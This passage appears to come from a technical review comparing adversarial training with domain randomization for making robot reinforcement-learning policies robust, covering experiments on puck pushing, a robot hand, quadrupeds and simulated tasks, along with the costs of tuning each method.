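The most useful result is that success under full-strength random disturbances rose from 38 to 92 per cent. The policy had not trained on random noise, so training against the adversary also helped it handle a different kind of disturbance. But a policy trained on random noise might have done as well in that test, as one nearly did on the humanoid in *Keep on Going*.

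In the second task, one simulated arm has 50 time steps to pick up a block and place it at a goal, while the adversary controls a second arm across the table and tries to stop it. Plain SAC trained with the second arm locked in place. Against the trained adversary, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in about 50 per cent of episodes and plain SAC in about 30 per cent. When the second arm moved at random, the adversarially trained policy succeeded about 64 per cent of the time, slightly less often than plain SAC.

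So the benefit on the second task appeared only against an opponent of the kind used in training. A robot that shares its workspace with people who get in its way might need that skill. Neither task included a test with changed physics, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an adversary when the problem is that the simulator has the wrong friction.

### Pushing a puck

Peng and colleagues, by contrast, randomized the physics in their puck-pushing study but did not train an adversary. They ran the trained policies on a real arm without further training. They measured each simulated success rate over 100 episodes with randomized physics.

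| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| No memory, randomized | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Last eight states and actions, randomized | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Recurrent memory, randomized | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The first two policies have the same kind of network, so the rise from 0 to 67 per cent measures the effect of randomization alone. Recurrent memory seems to add more. The policy that had it succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the one with a fixed history in 14 of 20, but with so few trials, chance could produce that gap. Neither gain shows what an adversary would have achieved.

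Peng and colleagues also held some parameters fixed in training, to find out which ones mattered on the real arm.

| Randomization in training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 89% | 28 |
| Link masses fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| No sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The two largest losses came from timing and sensor noise, even though the random delays added an average of only 1 to 8 milliseconds to a 40-millisecond control step. A force adversary that pushed the puck could imitate a friction error, but it couldn't train the policy to handle noisy sensor readings. Adding one to a simulator with perfect sensors might therefore have left the arm's biggest problem unsolved.

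The randomized policy also worked under a change that no parameter described exactly. A packet of chips attached to the bottom of the puck reduced its friction and shifted as the puck moved, but the recurrent policy still succeeded 91 per cent of the time.

### Randomized physics on a robot hand

OpenAI's researchers trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a series of target orientations and, in a separate task, to carry out the moves that solve a Rubik's cube. They used PPO, a recurrent policy and automatic domain randomization, which sets the randomization ranges during training.

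Training starts with a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand. In some episodes, the algorithm fixes one parameter at one end of its current range and draws the others at random. After 240 such episodes, it averages the number of targets the hand reached. It widens the range slightly if the average is at least 20 and narrows it if the average is 10 or less. The simulator therefore becomes more varied only as the policy improves.

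The table compares this with ranges the researchers set by hand for an earlier project. It gives the average number of consecutive targets reached, with a maximum of 50. Each real-hand figure comes from ten trials.

| Training | Block, simulation | Block, real hand | Rubik's cube, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Automatic ranges, similar training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
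| Automatic ranges, much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 26.8 |

A full solution in the cube test required 43 successful moves, and the best policy completed one in two of ten trials. The manually set ranges did badly partly because the researchers hadn't retuned them after changing the hand and its simulator.

On the block task, the first two policies scored almost the same in simulation but differed fivefold on the real hand. The simulated test gave the first policy an advantage because its conditions were very similar to the manually chosen ranges. A close result in simulation may therefore be a poor guide to which policy will work on a robot, and most comparisons of adversaries with randomization were run only in simulation.

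*DeXtreme* (2022) also applied automatic domain randomization to in-hand manipulation and measured it both in training and in the real world.

### An adversary with random weights

Automatic randomization can widen a parameter's range but can't vary an effect that the simulator leaves out. To cover such effects, OpenAI's researchers added a "random network adversary". Like the adversary in RARL, this network disturbs the robot, but it is never trained. The simulator draws new random weights for it at the start of each episode and keeps them until the end.

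The network receives the noisy fingertip positions and the cube's position, orientation and face angles. It replaces a share α of each of the hand's commands with its own, like the action adversary in RRLS. It also applies a force and a torque to the object or, for the Rubik's cube, to each of the small cubes separately. The simulator scales the forces by each part's mass, and β sets their overall strength. Automatic randomization adjusts the ranges of α and β during training, and the values can differ between joints and between parts.

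Within an episode, the disturbance depends on what the hand and the cube are doing, so it is more like a sticking joint or a slack tendon than like noise that changes at every step. A policy with memory can learn the pattern and adjust to it. The pattern changes in the next episode, so the policy can't rely on one memorized counter-move, as it could against the single adversary in the wind example. Redrawing the weights is much like drawing from a very large population of adversaries, none of them trained to find the policy's weaknesses.

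The hand's policy appears to have used its memory in this way. Across 10,000 simulated trials, its average time to flip the cube fell to roughly 4 seconds, about 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the next flip took longer again. When they redrew the physics instead, the policy also failed more often for a while, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.

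The researchers tried three sources for the disturbance: random perturbations, an adversary trained in a zero-sum game (with and without memory), and the random network. The random network gave the best transfer from one set of simulated conditions to another. This surprised the researchers, who attribute it to the random network's more varied disturbances, although the trained adversary is a stronger opponent.

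If the result holds, it counts against the idea that the disturbance has to be learned. It also suggests why plain random forces may be a poor control. The two random methods differed mainly in whether the disturbance followed a pattern, and the patterned one did better. But the description gives no scores, number of training runs or settings for the trained adversary, which may have lost only because it was badly tuned. The comparison also took place in simulation, where the same project's hand-set and automatic ranges had looked almost equal.

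The real-hand results also do not show how much the random network contributed, because they compare policies with different ranges and amounts of training, not policies with and without the network. The hand-set policy reused the earlier project's list of randomizations, which may have differed from the automatic policy's list in more than the ranges. Some of the gain credited to automatic ranges could therefore have come from the random network.

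All three disturbances were added to randomized physics, so the experiment shows only that the adversary did worse than another added disturbance. It did not test the adversary as an alternative to randomization.

### What contact changes

Results from walking robots may not carry over to manipulation, for physical reasons. Muratore and colleagues note that physics engines differ in how they model friction and contact, and that these models are decisive for manipulation. A walking robot needs contact with the ground mainly to move itself, whereas an arm can control an object only while touching it.

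Contact can make the effect of a disturbance abrupt. Suppose that two fingers each press on a 0.5 kg object with 7 N, the force of the Baxter's weak grip, and that the friction coefficient is 0.5. Friction can then support up to 7 N. The object weighs 4.9 N. The Baxter's shaking motion has an amplitude of 25 millimetres and repeats twice a second, so its peak acceleration is

$$0.025\times(2\pi\times 2)^2\approx 3.9\ \text{m/s}^2$$

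A vertical shake of this kind adds about 2 N to the load, bringing the total to 6.9 N, and the object stays in place. If the friction coefficient is 0.45 instead, friction can support only 6.3 N and the object slips. With the full grip of 35 N per finger, neither the shake nor the lower friction comes close to dislodging it.

An adversary that is slightly too weak may therefore have no visible effect on the return, so it has little to learn from. One that is slightly too strong may make the robot drop the object and end the episode. Randomized friction has the same threshold, but random draws can fall on both sides of it without a search. Pinto and colleagues dealt with this problem by weakening the grip during adversarial training so that the adversary would win more often.

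The designer also has to decide what to disturb. If a force adversary pushes only the arm, it can't affect a puck that the arm isn't touching, so it can't make the puck slide further after the arm lets go. Pushing the puck directly would do that but wouldn't imitate a weak motor in the arm. The random network adversary disturbs both the hand's commands and the object, and Peng and colleagues randomized both the arm and the puck. A fair comparison with their method would have to let the learned adversary disturb both too.

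Manipulation also gives an adversary simple ways to make a task impossible. In the two-arm task, the rival sometimes reached the block first and pushed it off the table, after which the first arm could earn no reward. Jian and colleagues put no special limit on the rival arm's movements because they considered it unreasonable to restrict another robot that way.

The Baxter experiments avoided this problem by letting the adversary act only after a successful grasp, so it could never prevent the robot from practising the grasp. The Rubik's cube project instead reduced the disturbance whenever the policy's success fell too low. Either rule could apply to a learned force adversary, but a plain zero-sum game includes neither, so the adversary can win by pushing the block off the table.

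## How much do the results depend on tuning?

Changing one setting can reverse a comparison of the two methods. On HalfCheetah, domain randomization went from the least robust method to the most robust when Vinitsky and colleagues moved its friction range. In the M2TD3 experiments, randomization and the parameter adversary nearly tied in worst-case performance, but lowering the maximum friction value gave randomization a clear lead.

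Most of the settings can be wrong in two directions:

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a randomization range | The policy meets unfamiliar physics on the robot | The policy becomes slow and cautious, or fails to learn |
| Adversary strength | Training hardly differs from ordinary reinforcement learning | The policy can't do the task and has nothing to learn from |
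| Adversary updates per policy update | The policy learns to cancel a disturbance that rarely changes | The adversary improves faster than the policy can respond |
| Adversary warm-up (steps before it interferes) | Disturbances begin before the policy has learned the basic movement | The policy gets little practice against them |
| Adversary learning rate | The adversary stays weak | The disturbance changes too fast for the policy to adapt |

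Which parameters are randomized and where an adversary pushes determine which errors the policy can prepare for, so these choices don't fit on such a scale. In the puck-pushing study, for example, the real arm failed in most trials when Peng and colleagues stopped randomizing the time between actions. Changing the other ranges probably would not have made up for that.

Results also depend on how values are distributed within the range. For example, a uniform draw between a third of the default and three times the default mostly trains the policy on values above the default. A logarithmic draw avoids this. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) describes the choice of distribution as a major influence on final test performance. According to the paper, training for average performance is acceptable when the designer can check that this average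 carries over to the real environment.

### Wider ranges and harder learning

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of randomization width directly. They trained policies on 18 simulated control tasks with PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model of the simulator's dynamics and plans with it. They trained each algorithm without randomization and at four levels of randomization. The numbers in the table are multipliers of each parameter's default value.

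| Ranges | Body mass | Joint damping | Motor strength | Friction | Link length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.5 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.7 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Broad | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–2 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.5–1.8 | 0.3–3 | 0.5–1.6 | 0.3–2 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Shifted test | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.5–2 | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.3–1.5 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

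One test used 15 environments drawn from the narrow ranges, close to the default robot. The other, the shifted test, used 15 environments from outside those ranges. Every policy ran for ten episodes in each of the same 30 environments.

Near the default, narrow randomization often beat training without randomization, and widening the ranges further could reduce the gain. More surprisingly, the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently do better than the narrow ones in the shifted test, even though they contain all of its conditions and the narrow ranges contain none. On the finger-spin task, narrow randomization did well in the shifted test with all three algorithms.

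Hamed and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between coverage and learning. A wider range includes more of the test conditions, but it makes the task harder and spreads the training episodes more thinly. Their ranges give an idea of how thinly. If the five draws are independent, the share of training episodes that fall in each test region is:

| Training range | Near-default test region | Shifted test region |
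|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.2%, and only its inner part |
| Broad | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.16% | 0.19% |

Widening the training ranges from broad to extensive cuts direct practice on the shifted conditions by a factor of 16, although both ranges cover those conditions completely. That figure overstates the loss, because a policy also learns from conditions that resemble the test. But it shows why training on the whole test range may not be the best preparation for it.

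The transfer results come from the best training run for each setting, so they are weak evidence of how often wide randomization ranges ruin a run. The experiments were also all in simulation and didn't include an adversary.

Hamed and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any of the three algorithms under randomization. Randomization greatly improved SAC on two tasks with a two-legged walker, but wider ranges lowered performance for several combinations of algorithm and task. RobustRLlib compared randomization on SAC with RARL on PPO and TRPO. Hamed and colleagues' results give no reason to think that randomization did well there because it especially suits SAC.

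### A robot that walked without randomization

Xie and colleagues found that Laikago, the quadruped that withstood sideways forces without training on them, also walked in the real world without training on randomized physics. Earlier researchers had needed randomization and further adaptation on the same robot. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their motors corrected joint errors more gently, with a gain of 40 compared with 220 in the earlier work.

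To test whether randomization could replace these choices, they removed the velocity estimate from a pacing policy and gave a trotting policy stiffer motors, with a gain of 160. They trained each version with and without randomized mass, inertia, motor gain and delay. The table gives the largest disturbance the simulated robot could withstand, averaged over three policies.

| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Uphill slope | Downhill slope |
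|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | 13° | 11° |
| Pacing, no velocity estimate | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | 4° | 7° |
| The same, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | 4° | 9° |
| Trotting, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | 11° | 6° |
| Trotting, stiff motors | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | 10° | 5° |
| The same, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | 12° | 1° |

Only the original designs worked on the real robot. Randomization greatly increased tolerance for delay, but it reduced the extra mass the policies could carry, even though mass was among the randomized parameters. With three policies per row, some of these differences could be noise (the 18 kg for stiff trotting has a standard deviation of 12 kg), but the gain in tolerance for delay is much clearer.

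That gain was also of little use, because the real robot's delay was typically below 4 milliseconds, while training randomized it up to 20. Xie and colleagues think the policies gave up performance elsewhere to handle delays that never occurred. Adding randomization to the original trotting design likewise lowered its top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

Randomizing delay alone made policies more tolerant of it. Policies trained without it failed when the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, while a policy trained on delays of up to 20 milliseconds still worked at 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing only the parameters that cause problems in simulation tests.

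Training with pushes did not make up for the missing velocity estimate either. Pacing policies trained with sideways pushes still fell sideways on the real robot because they had no good estimate of how fast they were drifting. These pushes weren't learned, but a learned adversary would not have given the policy the missing information.

The result depends on the robot and the task. Laikago's manufacturer had measured its body mass to within about 5 per cent, and the gaits were moderate. In Peng and colleagues' puck task, by contrast, a memoryless policy trained without randomization never succeeded on the real arm. Xie and colleagues name the quadruped Minitaur as a robot with enough delay that the delay must be randomized.

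### Ranges that adjust themselves

Since a good width depends on what the policy can learn, several methods adjust the ranges during training. In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019), Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues looked for the widest distribution on which the policy still succeeds. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, used for its robot hand the same year, also adjusts the ranges during training.

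Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a constrained optimization problem in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*. Their method, DORAEMON, updates the distribution $p_\phi$ by solving

$$\max_\phi\;H(p_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\xi\sim p_\phi}(\text{success})\ge\alpha,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})\le\epsilon$$

The entropy $H$ measures how spread out the distribution is. The first constraint keeps the policy's success rate at or above α, and the second limits how far the distribution can move in one update.

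For independent uniform ranges, the entropy is the sum of the logarithms of their widths, so doubling any range adds the same amount of entropy. The method therefore widens the ranges where extra variety lowers success least. Suppose the policy succeeds in 90 per cent of episodes and the minimum success rate, α, is 70 per cent. If doubling the friction range would lower success to 85 per cent and doubling the mass range would lower it to 60 per cent, the method can double only the friction range.

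That is a sensible rule for a designer who knows nothing about the real robot, but it doesn't identify which errors matter on that robot. A delay range could keep widening because the policy still succeeds in simulation, producing the kind of unnecessary robustness that slowed Laikago down. The designer still has to choose the list of parameters, the definition of success and α.

In later work, *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) learned a more flexible distribution with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution. It can make stiff joints and weak motors occur together, which independent ranges rarely do. The team reports more robust policies than with simpler learned distributions in six simulated tasks and one real one.

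Active domain randomization instead learns where to sample within ranges the designer has set. Mehta and colleagues still had to raise the lower limit on engine strength by hand when their sampler converged on engines too weak for landing.

### The settings of an adversary

RobustRLlib illustrates how much an adversary's settings can vary from task to task. The table lists the settings Chen and colleagues used for RARL. The zero-force probability is the chance that the adversary applies no disturbance.

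| Task | Base learner | Adversary strength | Policy updates : adversary updates | Warm-up steps | Zero-force probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah | PPO or TRPO | 5 N | 1:1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching arm | PPO or TRPO | 0.1 on the movement command | 1:1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball in a maze | PPO or TRPO | 10 N | 2:1 | 50,000 | 0.25 |
| Car racing | PPO | 5 | 2:1 | 40,000 | 0.25 |
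| Car racing | TRPO | 2 | 5:1 | 300,000 | 0.5 |

On the racing game, the TRPO version has a weaker adversary that starts later, updates less often and does nothing half the time. Its learning rate is also a twentieth of that for TRPO's adversaries on the other tasks. All five changes make the adversary easier to withstand. The PPO version of the same task received less protection, perhaps because it needed less, so adversary settings that work for one base learner may not suit another.

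The three walking and running robots, by contrast, share every value in the table, although they differ in weight and in where the adversary pushes. A limit of 5 N may work for all three, or it may be a default that nobody adjusted. With only one value per robot, we can't tell how much RARL would gain or lose at 2 N or 10 N.

Domain randomization had fewer settings that changed between tasks, and most of its ranges stayed within 10 per cent of the default. But Chen and colleagues also adjusted its base learner, SAC. On the reaching arm, they used about three times SAC's usual learning rate and a lower discount factor.

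Researchers have measured how results change with the adversary's strength less often than they have with the width of the randomization range. Among the comparisons with random disturbances, Zhang and colleagues' humanoid experiment comes closest to such a measurement. As they increased the penalty for each attack, performance rose and then fell, so an intermediate attack frequency worked best. Jian and colleagues needed many trials to settle on a limit of 0.6 for their robot claw.

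*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) compared two update schedules for ROLAH, its method for training a policy against a group of adversaries. One updates every adversary in each iteration, and the other updates only those that currently hurt the policy most. The table gives normalized returns on Hopper over ten seeds.

| Test | All adversaries updated | Only the worst updated |
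|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Random action noise | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Worst adversary | 0.63 | 0.84 |

Updating fewer adversaries raised the score against the worst adversary by a third and also improved the score without any disturbance. This one-third gain from one scheduling choice is larger than many of the gaps between randomization and RARL. However, the scores against the worst adversary varied a lot between seeds, with spreads of 0.22 and 0.14.

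### Adversaries that adjust their own strength

Muratore and colleagues call the adversary's power a sensitive setting, and some methods try to control it automatically, much as automatic randomization controls a range. Reddi and colleagues, whose adversary grows more skilled during training, control how well it chooses its disturbances instead of how hard it can push. Leaving out a similar term for the policy, their objective is

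$$\max_\pi\;\min_\nu\;J(\pi,\nu)-\alpha\,H(\nu)$$

where $H(\nu)$ is the entropy of the adversary's actions and α is a temperature. A high temperature makes randomness worth more to the adversary than harm, so it acts at random. At zero, it only tries to lower the return.

Suppose the adversary can push left, which leaves the policy with a return of 40, or right, which leaves it with 60. It pushes left with probability

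$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(60-40)/\alpha}}$$

This is 55 per cent at a temperature of 100, 88 per cent at 10 and almost 100 per cent at 1. The QARL method starts with a random adversary, which is close to a random-force control, and lowers the temperature while tracking the policy's progress until it ends with RARL.

Reddi and colleagues introduced QARL because RARL can be unstable even on simple linear systems. They report that QARL performs better and is more robust than RARL, but it still needs a limit on the adversary's force. If the limit is too high, a skilled adversary can make the task impossible, no matter how gradually it became skilled.

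*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly limits how much an attack can reduce the achievable return. In any situation, the return achievable under the worst attack is lower than the return achievable without an attack. The method restricts the adversary so that the policy can still achieve the worst-attack return plus a chosen fraction of the gap. If the two returns are 20 and 100 and the fraction is a half, a return of 60 must remain achievable.

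The size of the allowed disturbance then varies from moment to moment. A robot might face a strong disturbance with both feet on the ground and only a slight one in mid-stride. According to the paper, this is a middle way between a fixed strength, which is often too destructive, and a randomly drawn strength, which is often too diffuse. The experiments used attacks on the policy's observations, so they don't test the idea with forces. The designer also still has to choose a number, now a fraction of the return instead of a force in newtons, though the fraction may be easier to reuse across tasks.

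### Why the training score can't choose the settings

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can try several settings and keep the one with the highest return, but with an adversary, the return depends on both the policy and the adversary. Some invented scores for three adversary learning rates show the problem.

| Adversary learning rate | Return during training | Mean return under fixed changes to the physics |
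|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Medium | 1,900 | 2,100 |
| High | 600 | 500 |

The policy scores well at the low rate because the adversary is weak. At the high rate, the adversary has stopped the policy from learning. The best setting's training return falls between the highest and the lowest, so no rule based on that column alone would find it.

Training return is also a misleading way to compare randomization ranges. A policy trained with masses within 10 per cent of the default faces easier episodes than one trained with masses within 50 per cent, so it will usually score higher whether or not it is more robust. A designer who picked the range with the best training return would tend to pick the narrowest.

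The answer is to score every candidate on the same conditions. The designer fixes a validation set of changed simulators $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_K$ and chooses the setting $h$ whose finished policy $\pi_h$ has the highest average:

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(\pi_h,\xi_k)$$

The adversary is absent from this test, so its strength no longer affects the score directly. Vinitsky and colleagues chose their learning settings by the mean score on this kind of test. A designer who cares most about the worst case should use the minimum score instead, since the mean may favor settings that are less robust in the hardest conditions.

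Validation scores are also noisy if each setting gets only one training run, as in that study. Suppose six settings are equally good and the scores of separate runs have a standard deviation of 1,000 points. The highest of six single runs will, on average, be about 1,270 points above the true mean. Repeating the chosen setting with ten seeds, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, gives a less inflated final score, but that setting may still have been chosen by luck.

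### The claim about well-tuned randomization

The claim that well-tuned randomization does as well as an adversary is easier to find in summaries of this literature than in its results. The closest published version comes from Vinitsky and colleagues, who instead treat randomization as the standard that adversaries have to reach. They say that a population of adversaries provides "comparable robustness and generalization as domain randomization" on their three robots.

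They add that randomization "requires careful parametrization of the domain we sample from" and that their adversaries don't need this tuning. Their evidence is the HalfCheetah experiment with two friction ranges. It supports the claim in one respect, because a good range was enough to put randomization ahead. But it doesn't show that a designer would have found that range without trying both.

"Well tuned" can mean that the designer trained the randomized policy on the test ranges, or that the designer chose good ranges without knowing the test, as someone building a real robot has to do. Vinitsky and colleagues call their randomized baseline an "oracle" because it was trained on the test ranges. Randomization had the same advantage in several other comparisons.

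Knowing the test ranges doesn't guarantee good tuning. On HalfCheetah, and on Zhai and colleagues' double pendulum, policies trained on the test conditions still scored below ones trained without randomization. In Hamed and colleagues' experiments, training on a range narrower than the test range sometimes prepared a policy better than training on one that covered it. Tuning a baseline well therefore includes choosing the width of the training range by validation score. Vinitsky and colleagues chose the learning settings this way but not the range, so their oracle could have been tuned further, even though it had more information than a designer would have.

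There is less evidence for the second meaning. In RobustRLlib, randomization outperformed RARL on changed physics even though its training ranges were much narrower than the test ranges, but on the walking robots it randomized exactly the parameters that the main tests changed. Peng and colleagues' puck study is a cleaner case because the final test used a real arm whose parameters they didn't know precisely, but it didn't compare randomization with an adversary. OpenAI's manually set ranges show the risk, since they came from an earlier version of the robot hand and worked badly on the new one.

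Someone defending randomization can reply that an adversary's settings also contain knowledge of the test. A limit of 5 N is a guess about the size of the simulator's errors, and if it is far too small, the adversary can't imitate the changes in the test. Pinto and colleagues chose by hand which body parts their adversary could push, and Vinitsky and colleagues think this may be why RARL worked better in Pinto's experiments. The validation set adds more knowledge, because a designer who chooses learning settings by their scores under changed mass and friction finds out which adversarial run suits those changes.

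The reply is correct, but setting a range takes more knowledge than setting a limit on the commands. A range specifies a particular quantity and its likely values, whereas a limit, such as the 0.25 that Vinitsky and colleagues used for all three robots, sets only how much may go wrong at the motors. An adversary is therefore attractive when the designer can't list the likely errors. When she can list and measure them, withholding that information to keep the comparison fair would make the test less like real engineering.

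A fairer protocol would give both designers the same description of the robot, the same validation set and the same amount of tuning, then test on quantities that were not varied in validation. For instance, both could validate on changes in mass and friction, then be tested on changes in motor delay and link length.

### What the tuning costs

Step budgets usually cover one training run. Producing a working policy also requires episodes that train only the adversary and runs that the designer discards.

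For an invented comparison, suppose that each policy needs 2 million steps of its own experience and that the designer wants five final policies per method. She tries four randomization ranges. For RARL, she tries three force limits with each of two schedules, one with equal blocks for the policy and the adversary and one with two policy blocks for every adversary block. If a policy learns from $N$ steps and gets $r$ blocks for each adversary block of the same size, the run takes

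$$N\left(1+\frac1r\right)$$

steps in total, which is 4 million for equal blocks and 3 million at two to one. She scores every candidate on 25 validation conditions, with 20 episodes of 1,000 steps in each, which adds half a million steps per candidate.

| Simulator steps, in millions | Randomization | RARL, separate episodes | RARL, shared episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning runs | 8 | 21 | 12 |
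| Validation | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Five final policies | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 44 | 25 |

The middle column shows the case where equal blocks performed best. A paper that counted only the policy's steps in the final runs would report 10 million for both methods. With RARL's 44 million steps, the designer could have tried 13 randomization ranges instead of four.

In the last column, both networks learn from the same episodes, as in the experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues and in Lee and Lee's CoDRA. The adversary then needs no simulation of its own, which removes most of the extra simulation RARL requires. Six more unsuccessful attempts at setting the randomization ranges, added to the four in the table, would bring randomization to 35 million steps, more than RARL.

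Randomization can require much more training if the designer tunes each range separately. Five parameters with three possible widths each give 243 combinations, and trying them all would take over 600 million steps. In practice she would scale all the ranges together, tune only those she had selected with a simulation test, or use an automatic method that adjusts them within a single run.

Vinitsky and colleagues used about 600 hours on 36-processor machines to compare five training conditions on three robots, and 240 of those hours went on tuning the learning settings. Reproducing the whole study cost about 180 dollars, or roughly 100 for someone who already knew the chosen settings. The tuning did not include other adversary strengths or a search over randomization ranges, so a fuller comparison would have cost more.

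Fewer training steps don't always mean less training time. Hamed and colleagues ran each algorithm in its usual configuration, with PPO on 2,048 simulated robots in parallel and SAC and TD-MPC2 on one at a time. PPO often produced a good policy sooner even though it needed more steps. Parallel simulation would also reduce the time an adversary's extra episodes take. Tuning runs are independent, so a designer with enough hardware can run them all at once, but RARL's alternating blocks have to run in order because each one needs the latest version of the other network.
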